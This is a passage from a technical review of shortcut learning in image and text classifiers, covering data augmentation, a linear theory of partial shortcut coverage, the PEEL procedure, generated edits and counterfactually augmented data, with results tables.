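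The first column of figures gives percentage accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data. The other columns give the change, in percentage points, on images where the scene, the object or both point to the wrong answer.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Wrong scene | Wrong object | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
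| Mixup | 98.3 | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

CutMix more than halved the accuracy lost to a wrong object but almost tripled the accuracy lost to a wrong scene. A likely reason for the increase is that a pasted patch often contains only scenery but still counts towards the label. Li and colleagues also list Cutout and AugMix as amplifying one shortcut each, but those changes are under one point. Each of the last three columns is based on about 250 test images, so that is a difference of one or two cars. There is stronger evidence that no standard augmentation helped much on cars with both cues wrong.

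Methods that use labels for the shortcuts have the same problem when the labels are incomplete. GroupDRO gives extra weight in training to whichever group of images has the highest loss. With labels for the scene only, it reduced the accuracy drop from a wrong scene from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a wrong object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. In both cases, performance on images with both cues wrong improved by about 12 points or more.

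### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photographs in the "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because carton factories put their names on their pictures. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The watermark also raised carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP, which were trained on web images. LAION, a collection of web images, also contains watermarked cartons.

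Li and colleagues then froze a trained network and retrained only its last layer with various augmentations. Repainting the images in other styles made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Repainting leaves the watermark visible and can make it stand out more. With AugMix, the watermark raised accuracy by 38 points. They conclude that every standard augmentation they tried amplified at least one shortcut.

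This conclusion is shaky for ImageNet, which has 50 test images per class, so the difference between 30 and 36 points is three carton images. AugMix also slightly reduced the watermark's effect on accuracy over all classes. In networks trained with augmentation from the start, Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and AugMix all reduced the watermark's effect on both measures. The gain on cartons reached 52 points with repainting, which is less reassuring. The UrbanCars result for CutMix is much stronger evidence than any of these.

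### Why covering one shortcut can expose another

The theorems on invariance described earlier assume that the perturbations vary every shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what happens when they vary only some. The model is linear, and each feature, core or shortcut, points to one of two answers. A feature that is right with probability p in the training data gets the weight

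w = log(p / (1 − p)).

If the features are independent once the label is known, these are the weights that logistic regression finds with unlimited data. The model classifies an input correctly when the features that point to the right answer have a larger total weight than those that point to the wrong one.

Covering a shortcut means randomising it in the training data. The shortcut then predicts the correct label half the time, so its weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it drops out of the sum. The other weights don't change.

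In this example, a core attribute is right 80% of the time (weight 1.39), and two shortcuts are right 90% and 95% of the time (weights 2.20 and 2.94). The table shows the sum for inputs on which the core attribute is right.

| Which shortcut is wrong | Neither covered | 90% one covered | 95% one covered | Both covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 6.53 | 4.33 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| The 90% one | 2.13 | 4.33 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
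| The 95% one | 0.64 | −1.56 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Both | −3.76 | −1.56 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

When only the 95% shortcut is wrong, the untreated model's sum is 1.39 + 2.20 − 2.94 = 0.64, so it answers correctly. After the developer covers the 90% shortcut, the sum is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.56, and the model answers incorrectly. The lowest sum in the column still rises, from −3.76 to −1.56. Alavi proves that, for the linear model in general, covering another shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group but can turn a particular group from right to wrong. This happens exactly when the newly covered shortcut was right on that group's inputs and the group's sum was positive but no larger than that shortcut's weight.

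The untreated model in this example amounts to a majority vote, because any two features outweigh the third. When the perturbations cover the 90% shortcut, only two features remain. The model then always follows the one with the larger weight, the 95% shortcut, so the core has no effect on its answers.

This suggests a different reading of the UrbanCars results. The weight on the 95% shortcut is 2.94 both before and after. The errors appear because another shortcut, which happened to be right on those inputs, no longer offsets it. A larger loss on images with the wrong object therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the object than it did before. The GroupDRO results fit this account, since one group got worse while the group with both cues wrong got better. The CutMix results don't fit, because the group with both cues wrong also got worse, but CutMix does more than randomise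 one shortcut, since it also alters the car.

Even without full coverage, the model gets every group right if the core's weight exceeds the summed weights of the uncovered shortcuts. For example, a core that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, which exceeds the 1.39 of a single uncovered shortcut that is right 80% of the time. Developers who can't cover every shortcut should start with those that have the largest weights.

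Covering shortcuts also lowers accuracy on ordinary data when the core is unreliable, because the shortcuts help when the core fails. In the example, accuracy on inputs like the training data is 96.7% for the untreated model, 95% with the 90% shortcut covered, and 80% with both covered. A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy would reject the only version that gets every group right.

The model assumes that all the covered shortcuts are randomised in every training input. In simulations that met this assumption, 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred, but only 35% did when half the inputs kept their original shortcuts. Partial editing leaves some weight on the covered shortcuts. In the bird pipeline sketched earlier, the background still matches the label on 54.5% of training images, so it keeps a weight of 0.18 instead of 2.94. The assumption that shortcuts are independent is stronger,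 because real shortcuts often occur together. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce transformers' reliance on several shortcuts at once, leaves the effects of interactions between shortcuts open.

### How many false accepts a model can tolerate

Developers usually use a program, called a validator, to decide whether to accept an edit. A validator can mistakenly accept an edit that changed the core attribute but kept the old label, such as a waterbird redrawn as a landbird and still labelled "waterbird". This is called a false accept.

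In the linear model, false accepts make the core look less reliable than it is. If a share δ of the training inputs are false accepts, the core is right with probability

p_δ = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

and its weight falls accordingly. Every group stays correct as long as δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the sum of the uncovered weights and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) turns that sum back into a probability.

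Suppose the core is right 95% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 80% of the time. Then σ(R) = 0.8 and the limit δ* is 0.15/0.9, or about 17%. At that rate, the core and the shortcut are each right on 80% of the training inputs. If the perturbations cover every shortcut, then R = 0, σ(R) = 0.5 and the limit is 50%. If there is a second uncovered shortcut that is also right 80% of the time, the limit drops to about 1%. A developer who can't cover every shortcut therefore needs a much better validator.

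Unequal classes lower the limit further, because the model also learns to favour the more common answer. With full coverage and a nearly perfect core, the limit is the share of the smaller class.

The worst case arises when the uncovered shortcut is right on every original training example. Suppose landbird photographs always carry one watermark and waterbird photographs another, and the developer's perturbations cover only the background. An editor turns a landbird into a waterbird but leaves the landbird watermark and the label "landbird". A model that ignores the background and fits this mislabeled image must also misclassify real waterbirds that carry the landbird watermark. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, a single false accept reduced the accuracy of the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. One real example with a misleading watermark would restore some weight to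 the core. A strong enough penalty on large weights also does this, because it keeps the model from fitting every example.

### Birds with a background and a watermark

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The background matched the bird in 95% of cases and a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark matched it in 90%. The images were built from separate layers, so the edits were exact. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five training runs.

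| Shortcuts covered | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Covering only one shortcut lowered accuracy on images where only the other shortcut pointed to the wrong label, by 3.8 and 5.7 points, and raised accuracy for the worst group. Covering both lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by only 0.4 points (98.9% to 98.5%), since the bird itself reliably indicates the label here. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the changes but not their size. With the average weights measured in the network, it would have predicted no errors in any group. The errors came from individual photographs in which the bird was harder to recognise than average.

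The worst-group figures are based on groups that each contain both kinds of bird. Because 78.9% of the test birds are landbirds, a model that always answered "landbird" would score 78.9%. The untreated network scores lower than that when both cues are wrong. These figures aren't comparable with worst-group scores under the more common definition, which puts the two kinds of bird in separate groups, because a model that always answered "landbird" would then score 0% on its worst group.

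Alavi then added false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other kind and keeping the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The first two columns of results come from training with a consistency term.

| False accepts | Background covered | Both covered | Both covered, no consistency term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 93.4 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 63.4 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 85.9 | 96.9 |
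| 20% | 16.5 | 78.9 | 86.6 |

When the perturbations covered only the background, 5% false accepts eliminated the benefit and left the network slightly worse than with no treatment. In a swap test that put the other kind of bird into each photograph, the share of answers that changed to match the new bird fell from 90% to 18%. When the perturbations covered both shortcuts, the same 5% lowered performance by little more than a point. The consistency term made the results worse, as it can whenever an edit changes the right answer.

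Before the experiment, Alavi had predicted limits on false accepts of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, which were far too high. Waterbirds made up only 21% of the data, and correcting for that lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, which matches where accuracy collapsed. With 20% false accepts, both shortcuts covered and the consistency term on, the network answered "landbird" every time. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

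### Cats and dogs with up to eight shortcuts

Alavi also tested a harder case than photographs with two shortcuts, training small networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images with four added marks: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time. Networks could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so every mark predicted the label better than the animals did.

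| Marks covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average worst-group accuracy (%) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 70.9 |

Almost the entire gain came when the edits covered the last of the four marks. Until then, the networks became less confident in their wrong answers, but those answers stayed wrong. This is consistent with the theorem that more coverage never hurts the worst group, but the improvement was of little use. A developer who tested after covering three marks might have concluded that the edits didn't work.

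Two of the theory's predictions failed. First, the theory predicts that covering another mark won't affect images on which every misleading mark is already covered, but accuracy on those images fell by 8.5 points on average, with most of the loss coming when the last mark was covered. The network had been using the marks to get the right answer for animals it couldn't recognise. The simple version of the theory leaves this out because it assumes that the core is always right. Second, the theory predicts a sharp limit for false accepts, but under full coverage the networks' accuracy declined gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30%.

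Alavi tested whether training with edits that covered some of eight marks would teach the network to ignore the rest. Instead, the network relied on the rest more. After training with exact edits that covered four marks, accuracy on images where only uncovered marks were wrong fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Those images fall into 15 groups, according to which marks are wrong. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 groups and improved in none. At least in this setting, the network did not learn a general tendency to rely on the animal.

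The most natural test for shortcuts, which counts how often an edit changes the answer, also failed on the eight marks. Randomising one mark changed at most 1.3% of answers, because the other seven still indicated the same answer. A procedure based on that count found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test based on the margin between the two answers found all eight in every run, and retraining with those edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%.

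### A procedure for finding and covering shortcuts

These results suggest working in rounds, with a new search after each retraining. Alavi calls the procedure PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate and learn.

1. **Propose edits.** The developer lists changes that should leave the answer alone, such as a new background or a removed watermark. The model's mistakes are a good source of ideas. One version of the procedure has a language model compare captions of images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with captions of images it gets confidently right.
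2. **Measure the change in the margin.** Apply each edit to held-out images and compare the average change with that of a placebo, a control edit of the same kind that leaves the suspected shortcut in place, such as a switch from one lake to another.
3. **Audit a sample by hand.** For every edit that moves the margin more than its placebo, look at some accepted copies and count those in which the answer should have changed. Discard the edit if there are too many.
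4. **Retrain from the starting weights.** Randomise all the covered shortcuts in every training image, and use weight decay and a fixed number of steps instead of training until the model fits every example.
5. **Repeat on the new model** until no proposed edit moves the margin more than a placebo does.

Repeating the proposal round matters because one shortcut can hide another. In one run on the bird photographs, the first round of proposals included only the background. The watermark appeared in the second round, after the background no longer explained the mistakes.

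The procedure depends heavily on the audit. Alavi included the swapped bird among the candidate edits as a trap. It moves the margin more than any real shortcut, so a search for influential edits will always pick it. With an audit of 50 copies, the procedure rejected it every time and reached 98.2% on the worst group, compared with 85.6% without the audit. Alavi's audits used the known contents of the images or a second model, so these results don't reflect the time and errors of human auditors.

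Fifty copies may be too few in practice. Even if all fifty are clean, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. That is fine with full coverage, but it is above the 3% limit for the birds when only the background is covered. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 clean copies.

The choice of edits also makes a large difference. Alavi gave one network the same number of edited images, but chose a single edit for each at random from a library that also held flips, crops, colour changes and a few swapped birds. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.3% but made the network rely less on the bird. In the swap test, only 45.8% of its answers followed the bird, compared with 58.8% for the untreated network. The background still matched the bird in about 86% of training images, so it remained a good predictor.

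On UrbanCars, the full procedure with exact edits reduced the loss from a wrong scene to 0.5 points and from a wrong object to 2.1 points, and eliminated the loss when both were wrong. Li and colleagues had earlier trained a separate last layer for each kind of augmentation, plus a classifier that estimates which kind of change an image has undergone and weights the layers accordingly. Their corresponding losses were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Both methods need an edit for every shortcut that matters.

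The procedure also yields an upper limit on the error. A model can be wrong on a validly edited image only if it was wrong on the original or the edit changed its answer. So, apart from sampling error,

error on edited images ≤ error on originals + (share of accepted edits that change the answer) / (1 − share of false accepts).

The limit for the birds was 7.8% to 8.9%, and the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit applies to one edit at a time and fails if the validator tends to reject the valid edits that change the model's answer. It also doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody proposed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same criticism of evaluation across the field. Tests on known shortcuts confirm that a model avoids those shortcuts, but they don't confirm that it uses the attributes relevant to the task.

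The automated search for proposals did less well than Alavi had predicted. The target was to name the true shortcut on at least four of five benchmarks. The search named it on two under strict scoring, and on four if plurals such as "watermarks" counted. The margin test was meant to reject bad proposals, but it rejected none of the 89 it could test in the first round. It originally compared edits with slight blurring and brightening. This standard was too weak, and 10 of 30 placebos passed. When Alavi later added a comparison with placebos, no placebo passed, but every first-round edit still did.

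### Generated edits that miss the shortcut

A developer can make exact edits only when the images come in layers. Ordinary photographs require an image generator that can follow an instruction such as "replace the lake with a forest". Alavi ran the whole procedure with such a generator and used a vision-language model as the validator. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Untreated | Exact edits | Generated edits |
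| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds with background and watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
| Birds with background only | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| Faces, blond or not, with gender as the shortcut | 44.8 | None exist | 42.8 |

Generated edits helped on three of the four, and also on two sets of dog photographs, but they recovered only part of what exact edits did, because many of them left the shortcut unchanged. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other, although some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, weren't meant to. No editor could reliably add or remove the watermark. False accepts don't explain the gap, since the generator repainted only the area outside the bird or car and damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the edited training images.

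By a rough calculation, if edits switch the background in 14% of the training images, a background that predicted the correct label 95% of the time still does so 82% of the time. Its weight in the linear model falls from 2.94 to 1.54, whereas proper randomisation would have reduced it to zero. An audit should therefore check both that the bird in each copy is still the same and that the background has really changed. The validator did check the background, but it far too often reported a change when there was none.

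Protecting the object was essential, because an editor without that protection redrew the bird or car in 75% to 81% of its attempts, and the object was altered in 39% to 81% of the edits that the validator accepted. Alavi also tried training a network to generate edits that change the classifier's answer as much as possible. On the cats and dogs, it learned to cover most of the image with stripes, and CLIP, the validator, still accepted about three-quarters of the results. A search for the most influential edit will find bad edits that the validator accepts if those are easier to find than edits that change a real shortcut.

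*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates new images instead of editing existing ones, and nobody has to name the shortcut. It groups the training images of each class by visual similarity, on the theory that images with the same shortcut tend to end up together. It then fine-tunes an image generator on these groups and produces more images of the rare ones, such as waterbirds on land. Finally, it retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Worst-group accuracy reached 89.5% on the birds with a background shortcut and 85.7% on the faces, well above Alavi's results with generated edits, although the two studies trained their classifiers differently.

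The method also has limited coverage, since it can balance only shortcuts that divide the images into visible groups, which a faint watermark might not do. It also needs at least a few examples of each rare combination to imitate. Because each generated image shows a new bird, there is no original to compare it with when checking the label.

### Rewriting sentences without covering the shortcut

The same gap appears in text. Natural language inference is the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often predict that it does when it reuses the first sentence's words. In the HANS test set, the paired sentences overlap heavily, but in half the pairs the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't imply "The actor paid the doctor".

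Alavi had a language model rewrite training pairs under 12 instructions, such as adding a negation, changing names or increasing the overlap, while keeping the right answer. The results are for BERT, a small language model from 2018.

| Training | All of HANS | Half where the second sentence doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| All 12 kinds of rewrite, equally | 64.7% | 31.7% |
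| Rewrites chosen from the model's mistakes | 62.8% | 26.9% |
| A method that targets overlap directly | 69.8% | 58.5% |

Alavi had predicted that the search through the model's mistakes would identify overlap or negation as shortcuts, and that the resulting rewrites would do at least as well as using all 12 kinds of rewrite. The search found neither shortcut. It found features of style instead, such as sentence complexity, partly because it looked for words common in one group of examples, whereas overlap is a relation between two sentences. Using all 12 kinds did slightly better than using the rewrites based on the search, and took less effort.

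Even then, the model was wrong on more than two-thirds of the pairs where overlap misleads. The instruction to increase overlap did increase it, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites combined complete overlap with a second sentence that didn't follow from the first. The rewrites therefore added very few examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

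## Adding examples in which the answer should change

Nearly all the perturbations described so far keep the original label. Training on them penalises a model for changing its answer when a nuisance changes, but not for keeping its answer when the core attribute changes. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in one attribute, labelled according to whether that difference should change the answer. Training on such pairs can penalise either mistake. In the table, the first edit comes from a real data set of film reviews and the second is invented.

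| Version | Text | Rating in the text | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" | 3/10 | Negative |
| Edit that changes the answer | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" | 8/10 | Positive |
| Edit that keeps the answer | "one of the worst ever scenes in a war movie" | 3/10 | Negative |

For a linear model with weights w, each pair sets a condition on w·d, where d is the difference between the pair's two inputs. The label-preserving pair requires w·d = 0, so the model must give "sports" and "war" the same weight. A model that ignores its input meets this condition, but it can't meet the one set by the label-changing pair, which requires w·d to be large enough to move the answer from negative to positive.

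The label-changing pair also teaches the model what to ignore. The words "sports movie" now occur once in a negative review and once in a positive one, so they no longer predict the label. If every training review has such a partner, the same is true of every word the editors don't change. The developer therefore doesn't have to list the shortcuts, and listing them was the hardest requirement for label-preserving perturbations.

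### The smallest edit that reverses a label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write such edits. The researchers drew 2,500 film reviews from the IMDb collection, half positive and half negative, after dropping the longest fifth. Workers had to edit each review so that the opposite label fitted, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, put scare quotes around praise, changed ratings and inserted asides. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. This gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Each edit took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65.

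The table shows percentage accuracy for a linear classifier based on word frequencies and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
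| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews had close to chance accuracy on the edited ones. It treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one, and workers had left such words in place when editing. After training on both versions, the classifier no longer relied on these words. Using eleven times as many original reviews helped much less than adding the 1,700 edits. BERT trained only on original reviews lost less accuracy on the edited ones, perhaps because it had already learned from far more text.

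The same workers, following the same instructions, edited both the training and test reviews, so some of the gain on the edited test reviews may come from learning how these workers edit. BERT could classify reviews as edited or original with 77.3% accuracy. Text from other sources is a better test. Training on the mixture of original and edited reviews, rather than on the same number of original reviews, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five models and these three sources, training on the mixture gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

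Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference. BERT trained on 1,670 unedited pairs scored 72.2% on unedited test pairs but 39.7% on test pairs whose first sentence had been edited, where always giving the most common answer would score about 35%. With 8,300 training pairs, most of them edited, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. Training on 8,300 unedited pairs instead gave 77.8% and 44.6%, so including the edited pairs lowered accuracy on unedited test pairs by about four points here.

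### Why the edits help

A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, uses a small linear model to explain the gains. A hidden common cause z influences both the core attribute x₁ and the shortcut x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁, x₂ = cz + u₂, y = ax₁ + u_y,

where the u terms are independent noise. A regression that observes x₁ exactly gives it the weight a and gives the shortcut zero. Now suppose the regression observes x₁ with extra noise of variance s. If a, b, c and all the other variances equal 1, the weights become

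3/(3 + 2s) for the core attribute and s/(3 + 2s) for the shortcut.

With s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. The shortcut gains weight because it helps recover the information hidden by the noise. A network trained on limited data represents the meaning of a review's words imperfectly, and the follow-up argues that this has an effect similar to adding noise.

The general formula for the shortcut's weight has b as a factor. An editor who supplies both a positive and a negative version of every review breaks the link between z and x₁, which amounts to setting b to zero. The shortcut then gets no weight, however noisy x₁ is. In a second version of the model, where the label causes the text, a regression uses the shortcut even without extra noise, and editing removes this reliance too.

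The theory predicts that if people can identify the core words, replacing those words with random ones in training will make a model rely on shortcuts and do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Replacing the other words should reduce accuracy mainly on familiar text. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in points, for a linear classifier trained on film reviews.

| Words replaced with noise | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
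| --- | --- | --- |
| Those people identified as deciding the sentiment | About −11 | About −28.7 |
| All the others | About −10 | +1.5 |

Both sets of words helped to classify film reviews, but only the first set helped with restaurants and shops. For natural language inference, noise in the decisive words lowered BERT's score on unfamiliar data by 21.3 to 31.5 points, while noise in the other words lowered it by 2.3 to 5.5 points. Because noise in the other words still lowered the score, the prediction held only in relative terms.

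The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the model's own attention scores to choose the words, which suggests that human judgement mattered. Edits by style-transfer programs were also less useful than edits by people, but those programs were much weaker than current language models, so that comparison is out of date.

### Core attributes that nobody edits

The argument that unedited words stop predicting the label also applies to words that should matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a sentence about two children eating pizza. If workers always reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking", only the verb separates the two labels. A model can fit these pairs without learning that changing "two" to "three" can also change the label.

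They analyse this in a linear model where each feature equals its strength times the label (+1 or −1), plus noise of variance 1. The example below has two core features with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, and a shortcut with strength 1. An edit moves a feature to a value typical of the opposite label. The weights come from least squares with unlimited data. The last two columns give accuracy when the shortcut is pure noise and when its relationship to the label is reversed.

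| Training | Weight, first core feature | Weight, second core feature | Weight, shortcut | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% | 50% |
| With edits to both core features | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| With edits to the first only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

In the last row, the second core feature and the shortcut have both lost all their weight. The model trained on these incomplete edits does worse than one trained without edits if the shortcut merely stops predicting the label, but much better if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

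Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none when the shortcut becomes noise. When the squared core strengths add up to 1, they put the limit for the edited features' share at 0.767, but solving their equations as stated gives 0.5. The share in the example is 0.36, below both limits.

#### Edits of one kind at a time

To test this on real text, they sorted the sentence-pair edits from Kaushik and colleagues by type. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones of a single type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show percentage accuracy on each type of edit.

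| Training edits | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swapped | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

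Training on swapped words helped with swapped words but lowered accuracy on all five other types of change. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that category covers many kinds of change.

The results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on swapped words or replaced phrases beat the baseline on all five types of edit tested, and only training on negation did slightly worse than the baseline on some. Just 683 of the 9,427 examples in each training set were edited, so the unedited examples may have kept the other core features useful.

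Varying the edits helped more than adding more of them. When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other sources. But when they added more edits from the same collection, the advantage over ordinary pairs disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples. The benefit also depended on the model, since training with edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

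Film reviews may suit the method better than single sentences because they offer more places to edit. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 26%, and by less in longer reviews.

#### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to insert "not". In the original sentence pairs, a second sentence containing a negation word usually contradicted the first, and the edits strengthened this pattern. Joshi and He tested models on pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on one set and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another.

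The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the answer "follows". The damage from this is harder to measure, because models trained with or without the edits scored below 10% on the half of HANS where that shortcut fails.

Telling workers to change as little as possible protects the nuisances from accidental changes, but it also encourages workers to repeat the same few edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews. In some settings, these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-made ones did. A developer can also ask for several different edits of each example and count the types of edit before training.

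Another option is to combine both kinds of pair. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) did this in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, using images in which people had marked the object, for instance with a box. They altered the marked region to make images that no longer fit their label, and altered the rest to make images that still did. This improved accuracy on images where the shortcuts no longer worked. For the bird photographs, the method would mean changing the bird in some copies and the habitat in others.

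### Removing the core attribute to expose the shortcuts

When nobody can write good edits, a developer can instead destroy the core attribute and train a model on what is left, as Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) do in *Nuisances via Negativa*. If that model still predicts the label better than chance, it must be using nuisances. The developer can then train a second model not to rely on them.

Puli and colleagues first prove that an algorithm needs knowledge beyond its training data to guarantee good performance across settings. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings in which one predictor is 90% accurate everywhere, but training the algorithm on labelled data from one setting leaves it no better than guessing in another. They prove this by constructing two families that require opposite predictors but share one distribution of training data, so those data alone can't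 be used to distinguish the families.

The extra knowledge in their method is a way to destroy the core attribute, which they call a semantic corruption. For images, they shuffle patches, filter out some frequencies or brightness levels, or mask the region that holds the object. For sentence pairs, they shuffle groups of words or hide the first sentence. One version of the method then has three steps:

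1. Corrupt every training input x to get T(x), and train a model to predict the label y from T(x) alone.
2. Give each original example the weight p(y)/p(y | T(x)), so that examples the first model finds surprising count for more.
3. Train the final model on the uncorrupted examples with these weights.

Suppose the corruption removes the bird from each of the 1,000 photographs and leaves the background. The first model then gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land. Each of the 475 waterbirds on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each of the 25 on land gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. Each group then counts as 250 photographs, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

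This worked better than standard training on waterbirds, on chest X-rays showing enlarged hearts and on natural language inference. Three of the four methods that Puli and colleagues combined with corruptions did about as well as with labels for the nuisance. Those labels are rarely available, so not needing them is a considerable practical advantage.

The corruption has to remove the core attribute and leave the nuisances, and ready-made corruptions do neither perfectly. Shuffled patches can still show a gull's plumage. The first model would then use the plumage, and the weights would partly remove a signal the final model needs. The paper bounds the resulting error by m·ε, where ε measures how far the first model's predictions are from those of a perfect nuisance-only model, and m grows with the size of the weights. A strong shortcut leads to large weights, so it needs a more precise corruption.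 For the birds, m is about 14, so an ε of 0.05 allows an error of about 0.7 on a scale that ends at 2.

The method also creates no new examples, so it could not give extra weight to waterbirds on land if the data contained none.

### Pairs that don't quite match

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, ask how much a developer can gain from a small number of imperfect pairs. Their pairs are of the kind that keeps the answer, such as X-rays of one patient from two machines. They train on the usual data under the constraint

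h(x) = h(x′) for every pair,

where h is the model. In a linear model, each pair requires w·(x − x′) = 0, which rules out one direction for the weights. In the ideal case one pair therefore eliminates one shortcut, and a handful may be enough.

Real pairs are less exact, because the patient may have moved or become slightly sicker between the scans. Suppose a pair changes the shortcut by 1 and accidentally changes the core attribute by 0.1. Strict equality then forces the shortcut's weight to be −0.1 times the core's weight, which is a small error. But if a second pair changes the shortcut by 1 and the core attribute by 0.2, both weights must be zero to satisfy the two conditions exactly. Enforcing strict equality on a few noisy pairs can therefore produce a model that uses none of its inputs, so any method that uses such pairs has to tolerate some mismatch.

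Bai and colleagues designed their method to handle such noise. For linear causal models, they prove that the error in a new setting is at most the error on familiar data plus a term that depends on how varied and how accurate the pairs are. This bound applies only to shifts in properties that don't cause the label.

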